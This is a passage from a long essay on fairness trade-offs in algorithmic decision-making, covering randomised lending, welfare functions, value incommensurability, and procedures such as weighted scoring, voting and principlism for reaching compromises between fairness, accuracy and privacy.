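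Lotteries also fill in the dent, so each cap again has a matching weight. With a cap of 0.15, the best mixture uses P for 72% of applicants and R for 28%, and its accuracy is 0.878. The matching weight is 0.44, but every mixture of P and R has the same score at that weight, so the lender can't use the weight alone to decide how often to use each.

This may not be an acceptable way to decide loans. The coin affects only applicants about whom P and R disagree, between 8% and 28% of the total. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) collects several objections to such randomisation. Randomising discards information the lender already has and treats similar members of the same group differently. Some methods also level down, by randomising one group's decisions until its error rate is as bad as the other's. A mixture of P and R need not level down.

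US lending rules add to the difficulty. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) quotes the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, who thinks equal credit opportunity must include the chance to be "evaluated the same as other applicants similarly situated". Chen (2018) notes in *Fair lending needs explainable models for responsible recommendation* that fair lending laws require credit decisions to be explainable. If a lender decided by coin toss, it could explain the decision, but the explanation would not help the applicant do better next time.

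*Attainability and Optimality* (2022) points out that applicants might also keep applying until they are approved. With even odds, three attempts give an 87.5% chance of at least one approval. The lender could prevent this by keeping the result of the first toss.

*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) offers a milder proposal, in which the chance of approval rises with the applicant's credit score. In one example, a White applicant with a score of 49.5 is between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as one with a score of 25, whereas a plain coin toss can give both the same chance.

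*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) defends lotteries for scarce resources. Lotteries seem most reasonable when people have roughly equal claims and a fixed rule would turn away the same people every time. Loans fit less well, because a lender can usually tell applicants apart. A lender could reasonably prefer Q because it treats similar applicants the same way, which neither accuracy nor the gap measures. Defenders of the one-formula reading would say the formula needs a term for this.

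### Welfare functions

A welfare function turns the benefits that different people receive into one number. Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, base theirs on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls. They ask which model someone would choose without knowing which of the people affected they would turn out to be. Their measure is average utility,

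W = (b₁^α + b₂^α + … + bₙ^α) ÷ n,

where each b is one person's benefit and α is a number between 0 and 1. The lower α is, the less an extra benefit counts for someone who is already well off. The measure can rank any two models, even if some people would do better under each. But the method does not maximise W. It minimises prediction error while keeping W above a floor that the developer chooses.

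Setting the table of benefits involves much of the moral judgement. For the COMPAS data, Heidari and colleagues assign a benefit of 0 to someone wrongly predicted to reoffend, 1 to anyone predicted correctly and 1.5 to someone wrongly predicted not to reoffend. Correctly identified reoffenders and non-reoffenders therefore count as equally well off, though the reoffenders may go to jail while the others go home. The objective has no separate term for victims of crime.

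α then determines how much a harsh error counts relative to a lenient one. Correcting one wrongly harsh prediction adds 1 to the total utility, while each wrongly lenient prediction adds 1.5^α − 1. About 2.6 lenient errors make up for one harsh error at an α of 0.8, and about 4.4 at an α of 0.5. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) offers a similar choice between increasing the total good and helping the worst-off, and leaves it to the designer's preferences.

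Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and their collaborators have developed a consequentialist programme, which judges algorithms by the results of the decisions they lead to. In their 2017 work on bail, Corbett-Davies and colleagues maximised what they called immediate utility:

violent crimes prevented − c × people detained.

Detaining someone with a probability p of committing a violent crime adds p − c to the objective, where c is the harm of detention relative to that of a violent crime. The best threshold for detention is therefore a risk of c. If c is 0.2, the court is willing to detain five people to prevent one crime. The formula assumes that all violent crimes are equally bad and that detention harms everyone equally, so it ignores whether someone would lose a job or be separated from a child. The researchers state these assumptions and say that the formula could account for how much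 detention would harm each person, though this is often hard to estimate.

The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues that people should specify the outcomes they want and search for the policy that best achieves them, without imposing a statistical fairness criterion. It considers colleges that want a student body that is both well prepared and diverse, and proves that several common fairness criteria almost always lead to an admissions policy that is worse on both counts than some available alternative.

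*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of diabetes screening, which patients can expect to benefit from if their risk is above 1.5%. To miss the same share of cases among White and Asian patients, doctors might have to screen White patients with a risk above 0.9% but Asian patients only above 2.5%. Some White patients would then have needless tests, and some Asian patients would miss useful ones.

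People are less likely to agree about the best outcome when resources are scarce. The same researchers simulated spending $10,000 on rides to court in a place where Black residents lived farther from the court on average. Maximising attendance brought 730 more people to court and gave Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half of the rides reduced the increase to 710. The researchers say no single choice is "correct".

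*Learning to Be Fair* includes this kind of choice in the formula:

utility = average reward − Σ λ × |average spending on a group − average spending overall|,

where Σ means adding up the penalties for all the groups. The researchers would set λ to match the outcomes that people say they prefer. But the shape of the penalty is a value judgement too, because the tenth dollar of inequality counts no more than the first. A squared penalty would treat large gaps as disproportionately bad, but it would make the problem harder to solve.

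The consequentialist approach also assumes that only outcomes matter. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* acknowledges that some people think it inherently wrong to base medical decisions on race. If the diabetes model left out race, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from. Someone who still objects to using race would need a constraint that rules it out, because a large enough benefit would outweigh any finite penalty for using it.

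Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025), in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, minimise classification errors while capping the difference between two groups' average "happiness". Happiness can be any number that a developer calculates from a person's record and the decision. In one artificial example, it is the size of the loan a person receives. Men ask for about $500,000 and women ask for $50,000 more, but the groups are otherwise alike. If the lender approves half of each group, women receive about $25,000 more per applicant. The new method eliminated this difference and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, whereas methods that aimed for demographic parity or equalised odds widened the difference.

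The name is misleading, because the method does not try to make anyone happier. Two equally miserable groups would satisfy the cap, and only the accuracy objective discourages that outcome. Equal funding also requires unequal approval rates. If the lender approved 50% of men, it could approve only about 45% of women. In another example, a person gets 100 happiness points for being classified as earning over $50,000 and loses one point for each hour they work per week. Someone with that classification who works 99 hours therefore counts as happier than someone without it who works one hour.

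### When one number can represent a ranking

These formulas all assume that a single number can rank the options. Three conditions are enough to guarantee this for ordinary numerical measures such as accuracy and the gap:

- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
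- Continuity: if a series of options gets closer and closer to some final option, and every one of them is at least as good as P, then so is the final option. The same holds for "at most as good as".

For a finite list of models, any complete and transitive ranking can be expressed as numerical scores. The lender can score each model by counting how many models on the list it is at least as good as. With a continuous range of options, a ranking can be complete and transitive even though no set of numerical scores reproduces it.

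No single numerical score can rank models for a regulator who always prefers the smaller gap, however tiny the difference, and considers accuracy only to break ties. At every possible gap, a model with an accuracy of 0.9 would need a higher score than one with 0.8, which leaves an interval between the two scores. Intervals for different gaps could not overlap, and each would contain a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as possible gaps. But a gap can be any real number within a range, and there are more of those than there are fractions. This is rarely a practical problem, because people measure gaps to a few decimal places and compare a limited number of models.

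Committees can easily violate transitivity. If three members rank the models P-Q-R, Q-R-P and R-P-Q, a majority prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. Completeness is more controversial, because some philosophers deny that people can always compare different values.

Even when all three conditions hold, the score need not be a weighted sum or an average of utilities. Heidari and colleagues list further conditions for their formula. Welfare must rise when everyone gains, must not depend on who receives which benefit, and must rank two options without regard to people the choice does not affect. Multiplying everyone's benefit by the same number must also leave the ranking unchanged. These conditions are moral as well as mathematical. For example, a college that gives extra weight to the success of disadvantaged applicants violates the rule about who receives which benefit, unless the benefits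 already include that weight.

### A compromise already made

Critics of the single-objective view can object that the formula only records a compromise people have already made. The representation conditions support this objection because they derive the number from a ranking, so the number cannot justify the ranking.

People who treat bias as one optimisation problem can concede this and reply that a written compromise is easier to inspect than an unwritten one. An applicant can ask why a lender values a point of equality at £250 rather than £300, whereas a loan officer's private judgement about how to balance these values is harder to challenge.

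How well this reply works depends on what the lender publishes. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a penalty weight does not show what gap the model will reach, and that developers can relax a requirement by lowering the weight and call it routine tuning. Outsiders can check a promise to keep the gap below 15 points, but a λ of 0.44 would mean little to most applicants. The lender could also publish the whole frontier, so that applicants could see how much accuracy it would have lost under a tighter cap. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor, 2024) describes a way to estimate the frontier without training a complex fair model for each point.

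## Values that may have no common measure

Under a single score, either one of two options is better or they are equally good, but many philosophers think that neither is true of some pairs. If conflicts between fairness and privacy produce such pairs, there may be no correct penalty weight for a developer to find.

### From several values to incomparable options

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values rather than one. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, trace the modern debate about comparing values to a 1958 lecture by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who suggested that different kinds of liberty can clash as absolute and incommensurable values. Bernard Williams later separated four things that people might mean by such a claim:

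- No single currency can measure every value.
- In some conflicts, no independent value can settle the matter.
- In some conflicts, no appeal to any value settles the matter rationally.
- No conflict between values has a rational solution.

The trade-off view needs only something like the claim that values have no common currency. The claim that no conflict between values has a rational solution would undermine it, because a framework for compromise is pointless if nobody can ever give good reasons for a compromise.

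Two values are incommensurable if no common scale can measure both. Pluralism does not imply incommensurability, because someone could have two separate goals and still trade one off against the other at a fixed rate, as the lender did when it priced a point of equality at £250.

People can rank options without a common scale. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) writes that someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose a banana without measuring both fruits in the same unit. Sen is more interested in options that remain unranked even after careful reasoning, where neither is at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for this stronger condition, and notes that pluralism alone does not imply it. However, Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, remarks that philosophers have used the word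 for "a jumble of loosely related ideas".

The philosopher Joseph Raz calls two options incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Ruth Chang thinks this goes too far, because options are incomparable only if no positive relation holds between them. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) argues for a fourth positive relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo may be on a par in creativity. Neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, but they can still be compared. If she is right, options that meet Raz's definition can still be comparable.

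### The small-improvement argument

A hospital might have to choose between equally accurate systems for predicting which patients need extra care. The systems differ in how often membership inference attacks succeed (50% is no better than guessing) and in the gap between two groups' error rates.

| System | Success of attacks | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Vault | 52% | 10 points |
| Vault Plus | 52% | 9.8 points |
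| Level | 60% | 2 points |
| Basic | 62% | 12 points |

Vault is better on privacy and Level is better on equal error rates. After careful thought, the hospital's managers judge that neither is better overall. The small-improvement argument concludes that they are not equally good either:

1. Vault is neither better nor worse than Level.
2. Vault Plus is better than Vault, because it is just as private and has a slightly smaller gap.
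3. Vault Plus is not better than Level.
4. If Vault and Level were equally good, anything better than Vault would also be better than Level.
5. So Vault and Level are not equally good, and neither is better than the other.

Raz's example is a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and slightly improving the legal career would still not make it seem better than the musical one.

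No weighted sum can reproduce the managers' judgements. Suppose they add the success rate of attacks to λ times the gap and choose the option with the lowest total. Vault and Level tie only when λ is 1, at 62 each, and Vault Plus then has a lower total of 61.8. Any other single score has the same problem, because if two options tie, even the smallest improvement to one breaks the tie.

Steps 1 and 3 rest on the managers' intuitions, which could be mistaken. Chang offers a version of the argument that relies less on particular cases. It keeps Vault's privacy fixed and varies its gap. Vault is clearly better than Level with a gap of 2 points and clearly worse with a gap of, say, 40 points. Assuming that no change of a tenth of a point could turn Vault from worse than Level to better, there must be some gap in between at which it is neither. Vault can't be exactly as good as Level at that gap.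 If it were, narrowing the gap by a twentieth of a point would make it better and widening it by a twentieth would make it worse, so a change of a tenth of a point would turn it from worse to better, contrary to the assumption.

### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Chang argues that ignorance cannot explain every case in which neither option seems better. It may explain the hospital's case, since its managers may have little idea how often anyone would attempt an attack, or how many patients the gap in error rates would harm. But someone who tastes a coffee and a tea can know that neither tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee. Chang also imagines an appointments committee that studies two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She takes this verdict as positive evidence that neither is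 better.

The hospital is more like the committee than the tea drinker, since it has no special authority over which system is better. Chang's reply is convincing when all the relevant facts are known, but people choosing an AI system rarely know them all. Sen distinguishes "tentative" gaps in a ranking, which more information or thought might close, from "assertive" ones, which remain after all the reasoning is done.

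John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, explains this by arguing that "better than" is vague in the same way as "redder than". Pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange, bluish purple definitely is not, and some shades in between are borderline. Whether Vault is better than Level may be similarly indeterminate. Suppose that any λ from 0.5 to 2 is a reasonable way to make "better" precise. Vault beats Level when λ is below 1 and loses when it is above 1, so neither is definitely better. Vault Plus beats Vault at every λ but beats Level only when λ is below about 1.03. The managers' judgements therefore make sense even if every precise meaning of "better" gives a complete ranking. *The small improvement argument* (2008) likewise concludes that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

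Broome once argued from a formal principle about comparatives, but he now accepts that it has counterexamples. His newer argument concerns a series of choices. Suppose the hospital buys Level when it could have had Vault Plus. A year later, when Vault Plus is no longer on sale, it replaces Level with Vault. Each choice seems permissible, yet the hospital ends up with a worse system than one it turned down. On Broome's account, at least one choice was definitely a mistake. If λ is below 1.03, the hospital should have bought Vault Plus, and if λ is above 1, it should have kept Level. Every possible λ meets at least one of these conditions. If the systems were unranked for some reason other than vagueness, it would be harder to explain what the hospital did wrong.

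Chang objects that people can settle borderline cases of a vague word arbitrarily. If a man is borderline bald, we may as well toss a coin to decide whether he counts as bald, and two people who classify him differently have no real disagreement. But two managers who disagree about Vault and Level can keep giving each other reasons, including reasons for a higher or lower λ. This fits the way people argue about fairness and privacy. Someone who defends the vagueness view could answer that moral words are vague in a special way that leaves room for argument, though Chang thinks they would then have to give a new account of vagueness.

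Chang also has to show that unranked options are comparable. If Vault's gap widened by a tenth of a point at a time, Vault would eventually be clearly worse than Level, and therefore comparable with it. None of these small changes seems large enough to turn an incomparable pair into a comparable one, so the original Vault must be comparable with Level too. If it is neither better nor worse than Level, nor equally good, the two are on a par.

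She limits this argument to values that people can balance against each other. Some people may call one system better than another only if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Under that rule, a tenth of a point can determine whether two systems are comparable. A version of Vault with a gap of 2.1 points is incomparable with Level, but a version with a gap of 2 points is better than Level.

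The trade-off view doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because its third premise is only that no formula settles a conflict without a further value judgement. If the managers don't know the right weight, they have to judge without it. If "better" is vague, they have to choose a precise meaning, and if the systems are on a par or incomparable, there is no correct weight to discover. But if ignorance is the whole explanation, the premise is about our limited knowledge rather than the values themselves, and more research could make it less important.

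### Optimal and maximal options

Sen calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. If Vault Plus and Level are unranked against each other, both are maximal and neither is optimal. The hospital can still reject Vault, because Vault Plus is better, and Basic, because every other system is better.

In Sen's example, a man called Ashraf can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf might reason as carefully as possible and still be unable to rank the two outcomes, but he can judge that either is better than the destruction of all of Iraq.

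An optimiser can help in the same way, by searching thousands of models and discarding any that are not on the Pareto frontier. People may then be able to narrow the list further without a precise exchange rate. A system with an attack success rate of 51.9% and a gap of 45 points could be on the frontier because it is slightly more private than Vault, but few people would accept an extra 35 points of inequality for so small a gain in privacy.

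In a separate paper, Hedden warns against the rule that an option is better overall if it is better in one respect and "not worse" in the others. When some options cannot be ranked against each other in one respect, this rule can produce circles in which each option is better than the next and the last is better than the first. For example, two systems might be impossible to rank on fairness if fairness includes both false-positive and false-negative rates. Developers can safely call the more private system better overall if it is at least as fair, but not if it is merely "not less fair".

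Philosophers disagree about whether it is reasonable to choose either of two maximal options. Sen thinks it is, and gives the example of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves because it cannot decide between two haystacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang thinks that a justified choice requires some positive comparison between the options. On her view, the hospital could justify choosing either system if the two were on a par, but not if they were incomparable.

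### Rights and lexical priority

Someone might be able to compare privacy with fairness and still refuse to trade one for the other. They may think people have a right to privacy, which limits what others may do to them whatever the benefits. Or they may give privacy lexical priority, which means ranking options by privacy first and using fairness only to break ties, just as dictionaries order words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

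Suppose Vault's makers offer an update that would cut the gap in error rates from 10 points to 1 but raise the success rate of attacks from 52% to 52.1%. Under lexical priority the hospital must refuse, even if the rise were a thousand times smaller, which is hard to accept. The philosopher James Griffin calls this kind of priority "trumping", because any amount of one value outranks any amount of the other. Chang doubts there are many real examples, since the usual ones fail when people compare an excellent instance of the supposedly lesser value with a very poor instance of the greater one.

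Griffin also describes a weaker form called discontinuity. For example, the hospital might decide that once attacks succeed less than 55% of the time, any gain in fairness outranks any further gain in privacy. It could then accept the update, but it would also have to let the success rate rise from 50% to 54.9% if that narrowed the gap by a hundredth of a point.

Whether a right to privacy forbids the update depends on what the right protects. If it protects patients from attacks that succeed more than 55% of the time, the hospital may accept the update. If the rate were already 55%, the right would forbid the same rise of a tenth of a point, however much the update improved fairness. If patients instead have a right to consent to new uses of their records, the hospital could not accept an update trained on those records without consent, even if it made attacks no easier.

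EU law on sensitive data combines a limit with a trade-off, because its ban has an exception for correcting bias.

Lexical priority can rank every option. A right only separates permitted options from forbidden ones, so the hospital still needs a way to choose among the permitted ones. People who deny only that there is a precise exchange rate can easily accept the update, because it is an improvement at every λ from 0.5 to 2.

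Raz offers another explanation of why people refuse some trades. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. He does not conclude that companionship is worth more, because that would mean anyone who chose the money was acting against reason. Medical confidentiality may be similar, if patients can trust only a doctor who would never put a price on their secrets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions people take part in.

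### Whether choices reveal an exchange rate

Managers who say they cannot rank Vault and Level will still buy one of them. A critic could object that their choice shows how much fairness they would give up for privacy.

A single choice reveals very little about an exchange rate. If the managers buy Vault instead of Level, and they rank systems by a weighted sum, their rate λ is at most 1, but it could be 0.9 or 0.1. Further choices would narrow the range only if the managers had a stable rate. If they also chose Level over Vault Plus, λ would have to be at least 1.03, so no single rate would fit both choices. The critic could call the managers inconsistent, but could not also say that their choices revealed a rate.

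Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, notes that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging. If the hospital needs a system by January, its purchase may show only that it ran out of time, not that it judged that system better than the others.

The critic's better argument is that people without a consistent exchange rate can lose money. Suppose the managers swap Vault Plus for Level, then Level for Vault, and then pay a small fee to swap Vault for Vault Plus. They now have what they started with, minus the fee. They could avoid this by sticking to an earlier choice. Chang thinks that people can commit themselves to one of two options that are on a par, and so create a new reason to keep choosing it. The managers' later choices might then fit a stable exchange rate. But if they acquired the rate by choosing, it cannot have been their reason for the first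 choice.

### Hard choices in designing AI

Chang uses "hard choice" to mean a choice between options that are on a par, and has proposed that a machine facing one should stop and wait for a human. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) questions whether this is necessary. People have long let ordinary computer programs make decisions, although the programs cannot recognise hard choices, and picking arbitrarily is not always wrong. Stopping the machine would also come too late for the hospital, because its hard choice arises when people decide which system to buy.

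Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, apply Chang's ideas to the people who design and govern AI systems. They link each of the three rival explanations to a different response to conflict. People who blame ignorance tend to favour preference learning, in which a system infers what people want from how they behave. Those who think values are incomparable are more likely to reject a system altogether, as some critics of face recognition do. Those who blame vague language look for equitable outcomes, often using fairness metrics.

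Dobbe and colleagues consider all three responses incomplete. Preference learning works poorly when behaviour is hard to observe or observing it would amount to surveillance. Refusal may not show what a fairer alternative would look like, and metrics leave designers or the people affected to resolve the underlying disagreement. They want developers to discuss hard choices with the people affected and remain open to dissent. In their account, this deliberation makes the options "technically commensurable", so any exchange rate in the finished system comes from the discussion.

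Chang developed her idea for a single person or authority, and Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge that they extend it to groups with different interests and unequal power. The extension makes the idea more useful for AI, but it combines the problem of hard choices with that of disagreement between groups. A patients' association might set λ at 0.5 and prefer Vault, while a civil rights group sets it at 2 and prefers Level. Neither faces a hard choice in Chang's sense, because each has a complete ranking. The hospital would still need a way to settle their disagreement, even if every value could be measured on one scale.

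## Procedures for reaching a compromise

A hospital may have to choose one AI system when a patients' association puts privacy first and a civil rights group puts equal error rates first. It then needs a compromise framework to choose a balance between these priorities and justify it to both groups. Some frameworks produce weights for a formula, while others set conditions that a decision must meet or rules for revising it later.

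### Asking a decision-maker for weights

Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney (2020), in *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility*, designed a way for policymakers without technical training to set the weights. Their example is a lender that uses German credit records, in which people under 26 had worse ratings. The lender earns $2,000 from a repaid loan, loses $10,000 on a default, and can set different score thresholds for younger and older applicants. The procedure has five steps:

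1. The developers define three measures: profit per applicant, the gap in approval rates, and a gap in error rates that gives wrongful approvals five times the weight of missed good borrowers.
2. They try 10,000 random pairs of thresholds, discard those that break the US 80% rule of thumb in either direction, and plot the rest.
3. The policymaker compares the measures two at a time and rates their relative importance on a scale from 1 to 9.
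4. A method called the Analytic Hierarchy Process turns the ratings into weights.
5. An optimiser looks for the thresholds with the best weighted total.

The comparisons need units, so the developers ask about $100 of profit per applicant and 10 points of each gap. Suppose the policymaker rates profit and equal approval as equally important, and each as twice as important as equal error rates. The weights are then 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the optimiser minimises

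−0.4 × (profit ÷ $100) + 0.4 × (approval gap ÷ 10) + 0.2 × (error gap ÷ 10).

If the ratings contradict each other, the system prompts the policymaker to redo them. For example, suppose a policymaker rates profit as nine times as important as equal approval and twice as important as equal error rates. These ratings imply that equal error rates are 4.5 times as important as equal approval, so rating equal approval above equal error rates would be a contradiction.

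| Policymaker's priority | Profit per applicant | Approval gap | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | $130 | 6 points | 11 points |
| Equal approval | $40 | 0 points | 14 points |
| Equal error rates | −$250 | 8 points | 0 points |
| Balanced, as above | $110 | 1 point | 14 points |

With the balanced weights, the balanced policy totals −0.12 and the profit-first policy −0.06, so the optimiser selects the balanced one.

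The main weakness is that the exchange rate depends on the amounts used in the question. By calling $100 and 10 points equally important, the policymaker values each point of equal approval at $10 per applicant. If the developers had asked about $50 instead, the same answer would have valued each point at $5. Careful policymakers could allow for this, but Zhang and colleagues expected people to find the comparisons difficult and had not yet tested the method on users.

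The scale also stops at 9, so no measure can receive more than 82% of the total weight (9 ÷ 11). Someone who thinks people have a right to equal treatment cannot express that view. A policymaker who gives equal error rates the highest possible rating gets a lender that loses $250 on every applicant, and would probably reconsider.

### Choosing from a display of options

Policymakers can choose directly from the options on the frontier instead of stating weights. Compared with the profit-first policy, the balanced policy costs the lender $20 per applicant and narrows the approval gap by five points, but it widens the error gap by three points. Policymakers can judge whether that is worthwhile without knowing what a weight of 0.4 means. They can also pick an option where the frontier curves inward, which no weighted sum would select. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches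 by asking policymakers to choose between many pairs of options and inferring their weights from the answers.

A display can make measurements look more precise than they are. Zhang's team measured the gaps on 200 people, of whom about 38 would have been under 26 if the sample had the same age distribution as the full dataset. Approving one more young applicant would change that group's approval rate by 2.6 points, so the difference between a gap of zero and a gap of one point means very little.

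The policymaker also sees only measured values. A graph can show three measures if colour represents one, but hardly six. As Fazelpour argued, a model's scores may not match the accuracy and fairness of the decisions people make with it.

### Combining several people's preferences

Most of these decisions affect people who disagree. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) imagine a court that must choose one of three tools for predicting whether defendants are dangerous. Tool A is fairly accurate but more often overestimates the risk for Black and male defendants. Tool B has equal error rates across groups but makes slightly more errors overall. Tool C is as accurate as A and has equal error rates like B, but it needs more sensitive personal data.

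Suppose a panel of five ranks the tools, and each member gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three members rank them A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A, so B wins with seven points to A's six. Those two then learn more about the data C collects and change their ranking to B-A-C. Now A wins with eight points to B's seven, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

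Other voting rules have other faults. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining the rankings of two or more people into a complete and transitive group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for any rankings that the members submit.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
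- No one member's preferences always prevail.

The points system breaks the third condition. Majority voting on each pair meets the last three, but it can produce a circular ranking, as it did for the committee that preferred model P to Q, Q to R and R to P.

Arrow's theorem still allows a fair vote in some cases. If a panel is choosing only a cap on the approval gap, each member will often have a favourite cap and like other caps less the further those caps are from it. With an odd number of such members, the middle favourite beats every other cap in a majority vote. Usually no option beats all the others once the panel has to settle privacy or accuracy at the same time.

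Zhang and colleagues argue that their method also suits groups, because researchers have extended it to combine several people's ratings. Ratings avoid Arrow's theorem by including how strongly people feel, but the result then depends on the method used to combine them. If the hospital were choosing between Vault, which is more private, and Level, which has more equal error rates, the patients' association might accept half a point more success for attackers to narrow the error gap by one point, while the civil rights group might accept two points. Their average is 1.25, which favours Level. If they instead state their rates as points of fairness per point of privacy, the rates are 2 and 0.5, and the average is again 1.25 but now favours Vault. Taking the square root of the product of the two rates gives 1 either way, so the options tie. Even this method assumes that both groups should have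 an equal say.

### What people say they would trade

The weights can depend on who is asked. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, surveyed a representative sample of 743 people in the US and 175 people who work on AI. The AI workers prioritised fairness more often, while the public put more emphasis on safety, privacy and performance. Respondents disagreed most about how to trade fairness against performance. Jakesch and colleagues caution that surveys can inform ethical reasoning but cannot replace it.

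Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States about specific trade-offs. Each participant considered an automated system for deciding either prison sentences, hiring, mortgage rates or health insurance premiums, and then faced one of two sets of four trade-offs. In the first set, participants weighed fairness against accuracy, resistance to manipulation and two kinds of privacy. In the second, they weighed resistance to manipulation against accuracy and three kinds of privacy.

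The table shows the percentage who put fairness first in three of the trade-offs. One kind of privacy meant that an employee could not work out whose sensitive data had trained the system. The other meant that an employee could not estimate how many women were in the data.

| Decision | Fairness over accuracy | Fairness over hiding who was in the data | Fairness over hiding the number of women |
|---|---|---|---|
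| Prison sentence | 20% | 63% | 73% |
| Hiring | 32% | 76% | 67% |
| Mortgage rate | 25% | 40% | 43% |
| Insurance premium | 22% | under half | 44% |

Preferences differed significantly between decisions only for the two trade-offs between fairness and privacy. One reason may be that the sensitive data was a criminal record in the hiring case and minority membership in the mortgage case, and several participants thought employers should know about criminal records anyway. But the number of women is the same kind of information in every case, and preferences still shifted. A lender therefore should not assume that weights from a hiring survey apply to mortgages.

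The apparent preference for accuracy over fairness should be interpreted with more caution. In the survey's example, the biased system favoured brunettes, and the only way to remove all bias was to make the results highly inaccurate. Someone could choose accuracy in that case and still object strongly to racial bias that made a system slightly more accurate. Bosri and colleagues chose mild wording so that people would answer honestly, and acknowledge that different wording might have changed the answers.

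Participants' idea of fairness was also broader than the formal criteria. Many thought inaccurate results were unfair because a low-risk borrower might pay too much. Some thought leaks of personal data were unfair because they could lead to discrimination, and others thought a system was unfair if employees could manipulate it to penalise particular groups. This makes weights harder to interpret. If someone gives fairness a high weight because they consider wrong predictions unfair, a formula with a separate term for accuracy will count part of their concern twice.

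### Justifying a choice

Other frameworks focus on the reasons for a decision. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) compares five approaches.

| Approach | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant value | Favour whichever value seems most important | Leaves no room for balance |
| Risk reduction | Give up some of one value to prevent a particular failure, then add safeguards | Developers may misjudge the risks, and the safeguards may be inadequate |
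| Requirements analysis | Chart how each design choice affects each value | The charts become complicated |
| Quantitative ranking | Score each option on several qualities and add up the weighted scores | Some qualities, such as equality, are hard to express as numbers |
| Principlism | Specify ethical principles and balance them under six conditions | Leaves much to the developers' judgement |

Principlism comes from medical ethics. It allows developers to override one value for the sake of another only if:

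1. they have stronger reasons for the value they favour
2. overriding the other value has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose
3. no alternative is morally preferable
4. they infringe the overridden value as little as possible
5. they minimise the harmful effects
6. they treat the people affected impartially.

Suppose a bank identifies customers by voice and could identify them more accurately by also using their faces. If a second password would prevent just as much fraud, collecting facial data fails the third condition. If nothing else works, the fourth condition still limits how much facial data the bank may keep.

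Two careful teams can meet these conditions and still reach opposite decisions. In the earlier example of a hospital choosing between two diagnostic models, a team that wanted the fewest errors overall would choose the model with the lower average error, while a team that wanted to help the worst-off would choose the model that made fewer errors for the hard-to-diagnose group. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that no approach suits every organisation. They recommend looking for conflicts early, setting priorities, and documenting the reasons for each trade-off.

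Bambauer and Zarsky would accept a wide range of answers. They complain that regulators demand accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias without ranking them, then criticise companies for whichever one they sacrificed. Their proposal is that an AI system is "fair enough" if it meets three requirements:

- It follows any priority that the law has explicitly set.
- It is not needlessly bad on any measure of fairness.
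- Its developers made the remaining trade-offs consciously and carefully.

A court could then reasonably choose any of the three tools, provided it considered the alternatives. It could not choose a tool that was less accurate than B but equally even-handed and intrusive.

This standard is useful for rejecting bad systems and protecting developers from inconsistent criticism, but it is less helpful to a defendant who would have received a lower risk score from another tool. It also depends on what counts as a careful decision, and Bambauer and Zarsky say little about which procedures reliably produce one. They recommend that developers document and justify their choices, but a company can write a thorough justification without consulting anyone the system will be used to judge.

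European law leaves much of this choice to the provider. The EU's AI Act requires accuracy, privacy and protection from bias, but Bambauer and Zarsky point out that it does not rank them. For high-risk systems, the provider's technical documentation must describe the trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are also drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283. If the European Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The draft creates no such presumption, so providers still have to choose and defend their own measures of fairness.

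### Revising the balance

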